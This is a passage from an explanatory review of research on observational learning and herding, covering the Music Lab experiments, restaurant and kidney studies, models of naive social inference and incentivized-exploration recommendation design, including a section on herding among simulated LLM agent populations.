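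Selection also affects how fast shoppers learn. Once a good blender has a good reputation, it takes about 24 more shoppers, on average, to produce 100-to-1 evidence that it is good. For a bad blender with a poor reputation, equally strong evidence that it is bad takes about 60 more, because half of them don't buy it and the other half are easily pleased.

Acemoglu and his co-authors gave conditions under which rational shoppers learn a product's quality, either from the full history of reviews or from summary statistics, and compared how fast they learn. More information does not always speed up learning, but learning is faster under a strictly finer rating system, meaning one that keeps every distinction another system makes and adds more.

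## From 2006: popularity and imitation outside the laboratory

In these models, shoppers learn from one another by assumption. When real neighbours buy the same blender, one may have learned from the other, but they may also have similar tastes, have seen the same advertisement or use the same shop. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns the private signals. Outside the laboratory, researchers need another way to distinguish imitation from these other causes.

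One way to tell learning from similarity is to look for a pattern that similarity wouldn't produce. Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in a working paper called *Observational Learning*, describe a study of pineapple growers in Ghana by the economists Conley and Udry. When the farmers a grower got information from had a good harvest, the grower moved towards their fertilizer use, and when they had a bad one, the grower moved away from it. Conley and Udry found no such pattern for an established crop mixture, where growers had nothing left to learn, so shared soil or weather was an unlikely cause.

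Even when people clearly imitate others, they may not be learning from them. A choice is easier to notice when others have made it, which economists call *salience*, and some people like to choose what others choose. Randomised experiments can show that people imitate others, but only some can distinguish between these reasons.

### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. They saw the names of the bands and songs, chose which songs to listen to, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

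The site assigned a fifth of them at random to an independent group, who learned nothing about other people's choices. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier people in that world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, and each world developed separately. Researchers could therefore check whether the same songs became hits each time, which is impossible in a real market because it has only one history. The independent group's downloads measured each song's "quality", meaning only its popularity when people chose alone.

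There were two experiments, each with about 700 people per world and 1,440 in the independent group. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and participants in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads.

A song's market share, m, is its fraction of all downloads. For inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which for S songs is

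G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S).

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. Three songs with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent have a G of 0.2. A song's unpredictability is the average difference between its market shares in two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with 5 per cent of downloads in four worlds and 1 per cent in the other four has an unpredictability of 2.3 percentage points. Overall unpredictability is the average for all 48 songs. To find out how much difference chance alone would make, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

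In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and less predictable. Both effects were larger when the songs were ranked. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. A world in the first experiment therefore ended with an average of only 17 downloads per song, so a few early choices could matter a good deal.

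Participants in Music Lab were randomly assigned to see the download counts or not, so the experiments show that the counts changed what people chose, but not that people treated them as evidence of quality. People may have wanted to know the songs that others knew, and in the second experiment a popular song was also easier to find. The comparison between the two experiments is less secure than the comparisons within each, because participants came from different parts of the teenage website and the share of women rose from 36 per cent in the first to 74 per cent in the second.

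### When the counts were false

Salganik and Watts ran a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), in which they reversed the download counts in two worlds after a starting period. The most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the count of the least popular one, the second most popular with the count of the second least popular, and so on. People downloaded the promoted songs more than they otherwise would have, so for most songs the false popularity became partly real. The very best songs, however, eventually recovered.

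Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argued that such recovery is normal. Suppose people choose between A and B, and most would choose B without knowing others' choices. An early lead for A can last only if the next person's probability of choosing A is at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. Suppose only 15 per cent prefer A, but by chance 95 per cent of the early choosers take it. If later people's choices fall halfway between their own tastes and the popularity they see, 55 per cent of the next group choose A. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75 per cent, so 45 per cent of the third group choose it, and the lead keeps shrinking.

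Van de Rijt applied this test to earlier experiments, some of which promoted a worse option and others an option that was no better.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices that favoured the promoted option | Share it then received |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon Asch's line-matching test, in which actors all gave the wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, but one person gave the right answer | 88% | 9% |
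| Guessing urns, after a large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing urns, after a smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Online petitions, over a million signatures against fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding projects, four planted donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Product reviews, four planted ratings against one | 80% | 48% |

The response was weaker than the signal in every case. Van de Rijt also split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the ranking by quality. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the roughly 0.79 expected if people had chosen alone, so the correction was nearly complete. In the second, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, and it fell in one world. The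 evidence that worlds correct themselves is therefore weaker when songs are listed by popularity.

The same is true of the upside-down chart. In all 20 pairs of songs where the swap had put the worse one ahead, the better one gained ground. But among later participants the best song beat the worst by only 99 downloads to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other, well short of its natural lead.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between two options, such as wallpapers, pieces of music or imaginary election candidates. Among people who saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option, A. Most participants saw counts that started with a false majority of about 93 per cent for A. Roughly half of the first hundred people chose A, somewhat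 fewer of the next hundred did, and B ended up ahead in all seven cases. Over the whole experiment, A's share was within five percentage points of its share among people who saw no counts.

In another version, the software linked each person to two earlier participants and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen A, the software recorded A as the person's choice. At the start, this happened to about 86 per cent of people (0.93 × 0.93). A's share grows whenever more than half of those offered both options choose A, as they did in two of the seven cases, the election candidates and a set of environmental proposals. Van de Rijt concluded that bad choices usually last because people can't easily find the alternative, rather than because they insist on following others.

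This conclusion may be too general. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports experiments, on matters of both fact and taste, in which an option attracts people merely by being ahead. Suppose that 45 per cent would choose A if the counts were equal. If any lead adds 3 percentage points, A gets 48 per cent of new choices when ahead and eventually loses its lead. If any lead adds 10 points, A gets 55 per cent and stays ahead. Consistent with this, wrong choices in the experiments lasted when the effect of a bare majority exceeded that of the difference in quality, and corrected themselves when it didn't. A lucky early lead is therefore most likely to last when the options are similar in quality, which is also when choosing the worse one does the least harm.

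### Popular dishes

Cai, Chen and Fang's restaurant experiment separates learning from salience better than Music Lab does. They worked with a chain in Beijing whose menu had about 60 hot dishes. In October 2006, they put plaques naming the previous week's five best-selling dishes on randomly chosen tables at five of its restaurants. At four others, the plaques named five "sample dishes", which included the three best sellers but didn't identify them as such. The other tables had no plaques. The data came from 12,895 bills, about half of them from the week before the plaques were introduced.

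Parties at tables without a plaque ordered any given top-five dish about 16 per cent of the time. The ranking raised this by 2.1 percentage points, or 13 per cent. When Cai and colleagues also allowed for differences between tables in the week before, the gain was 3 points, or about 18 per cent. The published version, *Observational Learning* (2009), reports an increase of 13 to 20 per cent. The list of sample dishes had no significant effect, even on the three best sellers.

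Salience alone therefore can't explain the result. Guests who saw the ranking also reported enjoying their meal more. There was modest evidence that the ranking influenced infrequent customers more, as expected if they had less information of their own. Cai and colleagues didn't test directly whether guests wanted to conform, but they thought this unlikely when the earlier diners were strangers who had already left. The two kinds of plaque were in different restaurants because the managers feared that using both in one place would confuse the staff.

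Two other studies of food had similar results. Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres (2022), in *The influence of food recommendations*, found that "most popular" was the only label they tried that significantly raised demand, and only among people from outside the region. *A Field Study of Social Learning* describes a setting much like the diners' street, in which students chose between two neighbouring fast-food restaurants with very similar food. The relative length of the queues significantly affected their choice.

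### Refused kidneys

*The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) studies the patients mentioned at the beginning, who turn down good kidneys. In the United States, doctors offer a kidney from a dead donor to compatible patients one at a time, in a known order. A patient offered the kidney knows that everyone ahead refused it, but not why. The patients rarely get to talk to each other, and the kidney normally goes to waste if nobody takes it within 48 hours.

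Zhang's data cover 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in Texas about 275 kidneys that somebody eventually accepted. Patients took only 2.9 per cent of offers, and on average the 34th patient in the queue accepted. Zhang's first evidence is 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from one donor and with identical medical data. The kidney accepted sooner went to the 30th patient on average, and the other to the 45th. This evidence is weak, because sorting each pair by which kidney was accepted first guarantees a gap. If every patient had a 2.9 per cent chance of accepting, the two would on average be about 34 places apart.

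The statistical estimates are more convincing. After allowing for the recorded features of the patient and the kidney, including how long it had been on ice, each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 per cent, so thirty refusals lower them by about a third. Zhang also fitted a model in which patients infer quality from refusals. It fitted the data better than models in which patients learned nothing from others or shared all their private information. Zhang also modelled and rejected the possibility that all the patients knew of some defect missing from the data.

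Salience can hardly explain this, because nothing draws a patient's attention to one kidney among many. But nobody randomised the refusals, so the evidence for learning depends on the model's assumptions about what patients know and want. In Zhang's simulations, patients use the kidneys much better when they know why earlier patients refused them. Some patients refuse a kidney because it is a poor match for them, which is no reason for the next patient to refuse it.

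### Planted votes and donations

Randomising the earlier choices solves this problem. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor found that a single arbitrary positive rating caused herding. A year later, van de Rijt and others planted donations to projects on Kickstarter, a fundraising site, and positive ratings on a product review site. Projects with four planted donations later received 8.2 times as many donations as projects with none. They received only 1.9 times as many as projects with one, and that difference could be due to chance. The planted donations didn't make projects noticeably more likely to reach their funding goals. Reviews with four planted ratings received only 1.2 times as many further positive ratings as reviews with none.

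The planted votes and donations were unrelated to quality, so these studies show that later visitors imitated them, but not whether the visitors were learning. They may have taken the signal for someone's honest opinion, or they may only have noticed the item because of it or wanted to agree with others.

### Thirteen populations of language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated Music Lab with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in place of people (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, October 2026). They built a separate population from each of 13 models. Every simulated participant, or agent, had a persona with an age, other personal details and favourite kinds of music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

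Each model had an independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720. All the influence worlds showed the number of earlier recommendations beside each title. Eight listed the titles in random order, and the other eight ranked them by that number. The total was 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, p, with its share in the independent world, q, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

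D = Σ p × log(p/q).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are the same, and it grows faster than the gap between them. If two songs are equally popular in the independent world, a split of 60 to 40 gives a divergence of 0.020, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.193, more than nine times as much.

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when only counts were shown, and four times when the songs were also ranked. The gap narrowed because ranking affected people much more than the models. Part of the effect on people may reflect a tendency to pick songs near the top of a list, which most of the models didn't have.

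More capable models herded less. Some models are classed by their developers as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as these with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranking. With ranked songs, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

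Unpredictability followed a similar pattern, at more than twice the human level among non-reasoning models and only modestly above it among reasoning models, though three reasoning models were slightly below it when songs were ranked. With ranking, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its quality did in all 13 populations.

The models corrected themselves less reliably than people did. Over the second half of a run, human choices moved closer to quality in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices moved sometimes closer to quality and sometimes further from it, and with ranked songs the average change was close to zero. Lower susceptibility didn't guarantee correction, although a longer run might have produced some.

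The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, while the models had to pick exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let the models pick twelve, herding fell, though the main patterns remained. They say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and the 13 models tested did not include newer ones such as GPT-5.6.

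### Does the question produce the herd?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised 2026) casts doubt on much of the research that uses language models to simulate groups of people. It reviews 576 such studies and finds that in about half, the instructions given to the models largely fixed the outcome. One study of false news, for instance, told the models to show confirmation bias. In 65 per cent of cases, six leading models shown the instructions correctly guessed what the experiment was about. When the researchers repeated five representative experiments without these faults, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

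They single out herding studies that simply tell a model that ten others chose A. Such a study measures how one model responds to a sentence, and nothing the model does can affect what others see. Hashemi and colleagues' experiment largely escapes this criticism, because the counts came from earlier agents' choices and separate populations developed differently. The agents also conformed without being instructed to.

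The worry about recognition is harder to dismiss. Music Lab is a well-known experiment, and the models in the review's pilot study were older and guessed the purpose only 51 per cent of the time. If more capable models recognise the design more often, some may be less influenced by the counts for that reason rather than because they judge the songs better.

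## From 2010: people who misjudge what others know

Most of the models so far assume that people understand how everyone before them reached a decision. In these models, a farmer who sees a thousand neighbours plant the same seed knows that nearly all of them were copying. Since 2010, economists have studied groups in which people get this wrong. Such people have a *misspecified* model of others, meaning they reason correctly from a false assumption. Some of these mistakes leave a group certain of something false, while others help it learn.

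### Counting the same signal many times

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied *naive inference*, in which people treat each earlier choice as if it rested only on the chooser's own signal. Eyster and Rabin suppose only that people fail to think through how others learn from the crowd, not that people believe others can't.

They chose a setting in which rational people always learn the truth. Signals are unbounded, and everyone's choice reveals exactly what they believe. Suppose diners take turns announcing the odds that the Lantern is better. The Harbour is actually better, but the first diner's tip favours the Lantern by 4 to 1. Every later tip favours the Harbour by 2 to 1. A rational diner starts from the last announcement, which already includes everything before it, and adjusts it for her own tip. A naive diner multiplies together all the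 odds she has heard, then adjusts for her tip.

| Diner | Odds for the Lantern, rational diners | Odds for the Lantern, naive diners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | even | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 256 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 8 | 65,536 to 1 |

The third naive diner counts the first tip twice, because the second diner's announcement already included it. The fourth counts it four times, and diner n counts it 2ⁿ⁻² times, so five later tips for the Harbour can't outweigh a misleading first tip.

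Eyster and Rabin proved that naive people always have some chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer in this setting. In their simulations, this happened about 11 per cent of the time with the signals from Smith and Sørensen's unbounded example. If rational people start from even odds, the chance that they are 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer at a given point in the line is at most 1 in 99, whatever they can see.

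Naive people can do worse than if they had learned nothing. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, a long line of naive people loses about 1/9 on average, while someone who always answered ½ would lose only 1/16. Three naive people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time may also become certain of the opposite of the truth, even though each would eventually learn the truth alone.

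The mistake does no harm if each person sees only the one just before, since every signal then counts once.

### Going against the people one observes

Avoiding double counting can require people to go against someone they observe, which Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call *anti-imitation*. Suppose that a newspaper review puts the odds that a café is good at 5 to 1. Two locals read it and then hear a private tip each, and both end up at 2 to 1. Each tip must have been bad news, since it lowered the odds from 5 to 2. A tourist who knows all three opinions should therefore calculate

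5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.8,

and conclude that the café is probably not good, although all three sources favoured it. A naive tourist would multiply 5 × 2 × 2 and get 20 to 1. For given opinions among the locals, a better review should lower the tourist's opinion.

This happens whenever two people have seen the same third person but not each other, and a fourth person sees all three. It doesn't happen when people announce their beliefs one by one and see all earlier announcements, because the latest announcement already reflects the information in the others. Suppose instead that people move three at a time and see only earlier groups. If all six people in the first two groups say they are 60 per cent sure of something, the next person should put its probability at 23 per cent. The second group had seen three favourable signals from the first, so they must have had strong evidence against it to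 end up only 60 per cent sure.

In another of Eyster and Rabin's examples, doctors see which medicines earlier doctors prescribed, but not whether the patients recovered. Good medicines cure 20 per cent of patients and bad ones 10 per cent. A doctor who sees one colleague adopt a medicine and 31 others follow should still drop it if her own first six patients fail to recover, because the 31 may only have been copying. A real doctor might persist. Eyster and Rabin suggest that this may help explain why doctors treated syphilis with mercury for some 400 years, though they admit it is still hard to prove that mercury did more harm than good.

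Milder mistakes have the same effect. If people treat their recent predecessors as even slightly more than one independent source, and never go against anyone, the group has a positive chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer. This holds even if they also give their own signals far too much weight.

### Why more links can make things worse

The harm from naive inference depends on how many others people can see. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, gave every link between a person and a predecessor the same weight q, roughly the chance that one sees the other. They assumed normally distributed signals and choices that reveal exact beliefs. Their formula implies that an endless line of naive people is only as accurate as

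(q + 2)/q

people who pool their signals. If everyone sees everyone, that is three people. With q = ¾ it is 3.7, and with q = ¼ it is nine. When a single signal is right 84 per cent of the time, these lines become certain of the wrong answer 4.2, 2.8 and 0.1 per cent of the time. In sparse networks, early people depend less on one another, so their choices contain more independent evidence. The cost is that beliefs take longer to settle.

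Dividing people into two groups that mostly watch their own members also makes mistakes rarer, for the same reason. But if people see only which option others chose, and not how sure they were, the two groups can disagree forever. Each person then sees a growing number of people in the other group choose differently, but an even larger number in her own group choose the same option as she did.

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested the effect of density with 1,040 people recruited online. People in groups of 40 took turns guessing which of two states was true, each with a private signal that was right 69 per cent of the time. Each person saw any given predecessor's guess with probability ¼ in the sparse groups and ¾ in the dense ones. The last eight people in the sparse groups were right 8.7 percentage points more often than if they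 had used only their own signals. In the dense groups the gain was only 4.1 points. Rational people in the last eight places of the dense groups would have been right at least 96.8 per cent of the time, so rational learning can't explain why the sparse groups did better.

In a second version, the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses, so their own were independent. The last eight were right 72.5 per cent of the time if they saw many guesses and 68.2 per cent if they saw few. Seeing more guesses therefore helped when there was no repeated information to double-count.

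### Misjudging how many people copy

Naive people assume that nobody copies. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, considered people who know that some others copy but are wrong about how many. Some people in line see all earlier choices, the rest have only their own signal, and nobody can tell which of the others saw earlier choices.

Suppose that 80 per cent of diners can see the earlier choices and that tips are right 70 per cent of the time. The Harbour is better, but everyone who can see the crowd is following it to the Lantern. Of the next hundred diners, about 14 will go to the Harbour, because they can't see the crowd and their tips are right. Each of these visits divides the odds for the Lantern by 7/3, since only someone following a tip would go to the Harbour. The other 86 go to the Lantern. Each of their visits raises the odds for it, and the more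 diners people think are copying, the smaller the increase.

If people correctly think that 80 per cent can see the crowd, each visit to the Lantern multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.94/0.86, or 1.09. Over the hundred diners the odds fall by a factor of nearly 70, so the wrong herd will break. If people think that only half can see the crowd, each visit multiplies the odds by 1.31. Over the hundred diners they rise more than 70,000-fold, and the herd may last forever.

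The opposite mistake makes people too quick to abandon a correct herd. Suppose the Harbour is better and the crowd is there, and people think 95 per cent of diners can see the crowd. About six of the next hundred diners go to the Lantern because of a misleading tip. People treat these six as important evidence and the other 94 as almost no evidence, so their odds that the Lantern is better rise about 23-fold. Beliefs keep swinging, and no herd can last.

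Between these extremes, people are certain to learn which restaurant is better. With the numbers above, this holds if they think between 71 and 87 per cent of diners can see the crowd. If fewer than 29 per cent can actually see it, a wrong herd can't last, even if people treat every choice as based only on the diner's own information.

Bohren draws lessons for public health campaigns, such as those on vaccines. If parents overestimate how many others decided on independent evidence, a false belief grows stronger over time. Authorities should then publish their evidence early and often, but they can stop once a correct herd has formed. If parents underestimate this number, the campaign has to continue indefinitely, because any correct herd will break without it.

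### Small errors that accumulate

Small errors are therefore harmless in Bohren's model. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, found a natural setting in which small errors matter. People get a private signal at the start, and afterwards learn only by watching the actions of a random sample of others. Those actions also depend on people's tastes. Everyone learns the truth if they are all right about how tastes vary in the population, but if they are slightly wrong, they can all become certain of one particular answer, whatever the truth is.

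As a simplified example, suppose that a phone's quality can be anything from 0 to 100, and that people buy one if it meets their personal standard. Everyone thinks that the percentage of people who buy a phone equals its quality, so that 60 per cent would buy a phone of quality 60. In fact, people are a little fussier, and the share who buy is one percentage point lower at each level. Even if people start out with the correct belief that the quality is 60, only 59 per cent buy. Seeing this, people conclude that the quality is 59, so 58 per cent buy, and so on until everyone thinks the phone is worthless. If the error were a tenth as large, the same thing would happen, but it would take ten times as long.

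Purchases here depend on what people believe about the phone and no longer on its actual quality. Frick and her co-authors call such learning "decoupled" from the truth. In Bohren's model, by contrast, people who rely on their own signals keep adding new evidence. Small errors are also harmless in a broader framework that Bohren and Daniel Hauser published in 2021. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) attributes this to the absence of decoupling in that framework.

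*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* also proposes simplifying what people have to learn as a remedy. If the phone's quality could only be 30 or 70, people would still infer 70 from a share of 69 per cent, and the error would not build up.

Errors about who sees whom can also destroy learning, even when they are arbitrarily small. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) proves this for a setting in which some people see no earlier choice and others mistake this blank for a particular choice. It leaves open whether, for any given pattern of observation, a small enough error is always harmless.

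### Mistakes that help the group

Mistakes can also add information. Ivo Welch, who co-developed the adopt-or-reject model of 1992, argued with Antonio Bernardo in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) that a few overconfident people benefit everyone else. Such people overrate their own signals, so they don't join herds and their choices keep revealing information. Overconfidence gives them a reason to ignore good evidence, which Peres and colleagues' scheme needed some people to do but didn't explain.

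Suppose one diner in ten is overconfident and always follows her own tip, and tips are right 70 per cent of the time. If the others know how common such diners are, Bohren's result implies that they eventually learn which restaurant is better. In the long run only the overconfident diners choose wrongly, 30 per cent of the time, so 3 per cent of all choices are wrong. Without them, the line settles on the worse restaurant about 16 per cent of the time. Each overconfident person does worse than her neighbours, but Bernardo and Welch argued that the trait could survive because groups with some overconfident members do better than groups with none.

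The others have to judge the share of overconfident people fairly well. With these figures, they are certain to learn only if they think that about 6 to 15 per cent of diners follow their own tips. Slightly underrating other people's information can also help, according to work cited in *Learning about informativeness* (2024).

### When copying makes a herd more informative

Copying normally adds nothing to what a crowd reveals. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Informative Imitation*, found an exception in which nobody makes a mistake. Each person in a long line decides whether to adopt a new technology and sees only how many of the last few people adopted it.

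Suppose people see the last two choices. Half of them have low costs and always adopt. The other half have high costs and want to adopt only if the technology is good. One person in five knows whether it is. If uninformed high-cost people never adopt, the share who adopt is 60 per cent when the technology is good and 50 per cent when it is bad. Two adoptions in a row then have a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.25 = 1.44 in favour of the technology being good.

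Now suppose that uninformed high-cost people adopt whenever the last two people did. If the technology is good, nobody breaks a run of adoptions, so in the long run everyone adopts. If it is bad, informed high-cost people break runs one time in ten, and the last two people have both adopted only 62.5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of good to bad after two adoptions in a row is now 1/0.625 = 1.6.

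Copying makes runs longer, and a long run is good evidence because many informed people have had a chance to break it. Someone who sees only two adoptions can't tell how long the run is, but the run is more likely to be long if others copy. Copying has no such effect if people see only the last choice.

One person's copying can therefore justify another's. If people start from even odds and high-cost people need odds of at least 1.5 to adopt, an uninformed person should copy if other uninformed people do and not if they don't. Both patterns are stable, and nobody is worse off when uninformed people copy. The effect can reverse if people discover the technology only by seeing someone use it or by learning whether it is good or bad. An adoption after a period with no adoptions must then come from an informed person, so it is strong evidence, and copying leaves fewer such periods. This matters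 most when few people are informed and most have low costs.

### Which mistakes people make

Naive and rational people make the same choices in the standard urn game and differ only in how confident they become, so the game can't show whether people are naive. Bohren reports that, in the experiment by Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues mentioned earlier, the participants with better signals broke 65 per cent of cascades after two identical choices but only 15 per cent after five or more. Participants' stated beliefs also changed roughly as they would have if every choice had revealed a new signal.

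The groups of four studied by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, who rarely went against the earliest choices, are further evidence of this, as is the experiment in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), in which subjects guessed repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri estimated that only about 10 per cent of their subjects in Indian villages, and half of those at a Mexican university, reasoned by Bayes' rule, while the rest went along with the majority of their neighbours.

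People count others' signals many times over, yet they also give too much weight to their own. Eyster and Rabin argue that these findings are compatible, because people can give others' choices too little weight in total while giving early signals far too large a share of that weight. Dasaratha and He's subjects seem to have made both mistakes. They did worse in dense networks, which suggests that they counted some signals repeatedly. Those who saw about eight independent guesses were right 68 per cent of the time, no more often than if they had ignored those guesses, which suggests that they gave others too little weight.

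People may give others too little weight partly because they are unsure how others decide. In *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, Foroughifar (2021) gave the same people equivalent information twice, once through other people's choices and once without them. They made more mistakes when the information came through choices, apparently because they weren't sure how others behaved and so weren't sure what the choices meant.

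## From 2014: recommendations designed to make people explore

People who see all past results tend to give up on good options too early. A review site or navigation app that aims to benefit all its current and future users may therefore do better to withhold some results. *Incentivized exploration* means using selected information, or payments, to get self-interested people to try uncertain options.

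### Advice without reasons

Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced the idea in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2012; journal version 2014). Their platform has a record of every past result but sends each person only the name of an option.

In their example, each of two options pays a fixed amount, the same for everyone who picks it, so one try reveals that amount. Option 1's amount is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2. Option 2's is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. Everyone knows these ranges and their own place in line.

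Person 1 picks option 1. If the platform publishes the result, person 2 tries option 2 only if the reward from option 1 was less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries option 2.

Now suppose that the platform keeps the result secret and recommends option 2 to person 2 whenever option 1 paid less than 1. When she gets this advice, she knows only that option 1 paid between −1 and 1. The average is 0, the same as for option 2, so she has no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that she tries option 2, to one in three. With any higher cutoff, option 1 would average more than 0 whenever she got the advice, so she would ignore it.

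The platform can ask more of person 3, because it may already know both amounts. It recommends option 2 to him in two situations. In the first, person 2 tried option 2 and it paid more than option 1, so he gains by following the advice. In the second, nobody has tried option 2 and option 1 paid between 1 and a new cutoff c, so on average he loses. If r is what option 1 paid, the average gain, weighted by how often it arises, is

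(1/6) × ∫₋₁¹ (5 − r)²/20 dr = 0.422,

and the average loss is

(1/6) × ∫₁ᶜ r dr = (c² − 1)/12.

He follows the advice as long as the gain is at least as large as the loss, so the highest possible cutoff is c = √(1 + 12 × 0.422) = 2.46. (The 2012 draft gives 3.23, but its own condition leads to 2.46.)

The same calculation gives the later cutoffs. The table compares what each person expects under this policy and under full disclosure.

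| Person | Is first to try option 2 if option 1 paid | Expected payoff with advice | Expected payoff with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | less than 1 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 6 | more than 4.45 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 7 and later | – | 2.60 | 2.25 |

Persons 2 to 5 expect to get exactly what they would with no platform, because the platform uses the whole benefit of its knowledge to persuade them to explore. Everyone from person 7 on does as well as someone who knew both amounts from the start. Nine people are already enough to collect more in total than they would under full disclosure.

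Kremer and colleagues proved that the best policy always has rising cutoffs like these. Trying option 2 loses less when option 1's payoff was low, so the platform explores in those cases first. It shouldn't explore in every case, though. In a line of 100, person 5 should try option 2 only if option 1's payoff was below about 4.07, because above that the other 95 people have too little to gain. The number of explorers is limited however long the line is. In the example, the losses from exploring add up to 2 on average, and each person from the third on can bear at least 0.42 of that, so five more explorers are always enough.

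The policy works only if option 1 might turn out worse than option 2's average. In the example at the start of this reference, the Harbour is worth 6 for certain and the Lantern 5 on average. The platform therefore has no private information, and it cannot persuade the first diner to try the Lantern.

It also works only if people believe that the platform keeps to its cutoffs. Suppose that option 1 paid 2. A long line of people would gain overall if person 2 tried option 2 at once, so the platform is tempted to recommend it to her, and she can't check whether it is following the cutoffs. If she suspects that it isn't, she chooses option 1 whatever it recommends. Economists call the ability to bind oneself to a rule in advance *commitment*, and nearly all the work on incentivized exploration assumes it.

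### New products and unfounded recommendations

In *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015, published in 2018 under another title), Che and Hörner studied how quickly a platform can push a new product, such as a film. They call a recommendation without evidence behind it "spam".

Suppose a new film has a 40 per cent chance of being good. Watching it costs 0.5, and it is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if not, so nobody watches it without a recommendation. If the film is good, the platform has a 10 per cent chance of finding this out before the release. It never gets good news about a bad film. If it recommended only the films it had learned were good, it would recommend 4 per cent of them.

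For the other 96 per cent, the platform can still recommend the film to one viewer in six. A viewer then gets a genuine recommendation with probability 0.04 and an unfounded one with probability 0.16. The 0.16 includes 0.06 for films that are in fact good. A recommended film is therefore good with probability (0.04 + 0.06)/0.20, or 50 per cent, which is just enough to make watching worthwhile. If the platform sent unfounded recommendations to more people, nobody would follow its recommendations.

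Viewers who follow an unfounded recommendation lose 0.125 each on average, but their viewing makes the platform more likely to find a good film in time for the next group. With these numbers, the gain makes up for the loss if the platform gives the next group at least two thirds as much weight as the first.

In the full model, viewers arrive continuously, and good news about a good film comes in faster the more people watch it. Right after the release, the platform can hardly have learned anything, so people would distrust many recommendations, and it must send very few unfounded ones. As time passes, it becomes more plausible that the platform has received good news, so it can send more. But if no good news comes, the platform grows more pessimistic about the film and eventually stops sending unfounded recommendations.

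Public ratings limit the platform more than private recommendations do, because everyone sees the same rating. Its best policy is to post an undeserved good rating at a random moment and keep it up until its own estimate of the film falls too low. People explore more slowly on average than they do with private recommendations. If viewers can choose when to look, some will wait for others to go first. The platform should then release no information for a while, send a burst of recommendations, and gradually send fewer. If viewers differ in how good a film must be before they want to watch it, and the platform can't observe this, its best policy may be to tell everyone the truth.

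### One explorer in a crowd

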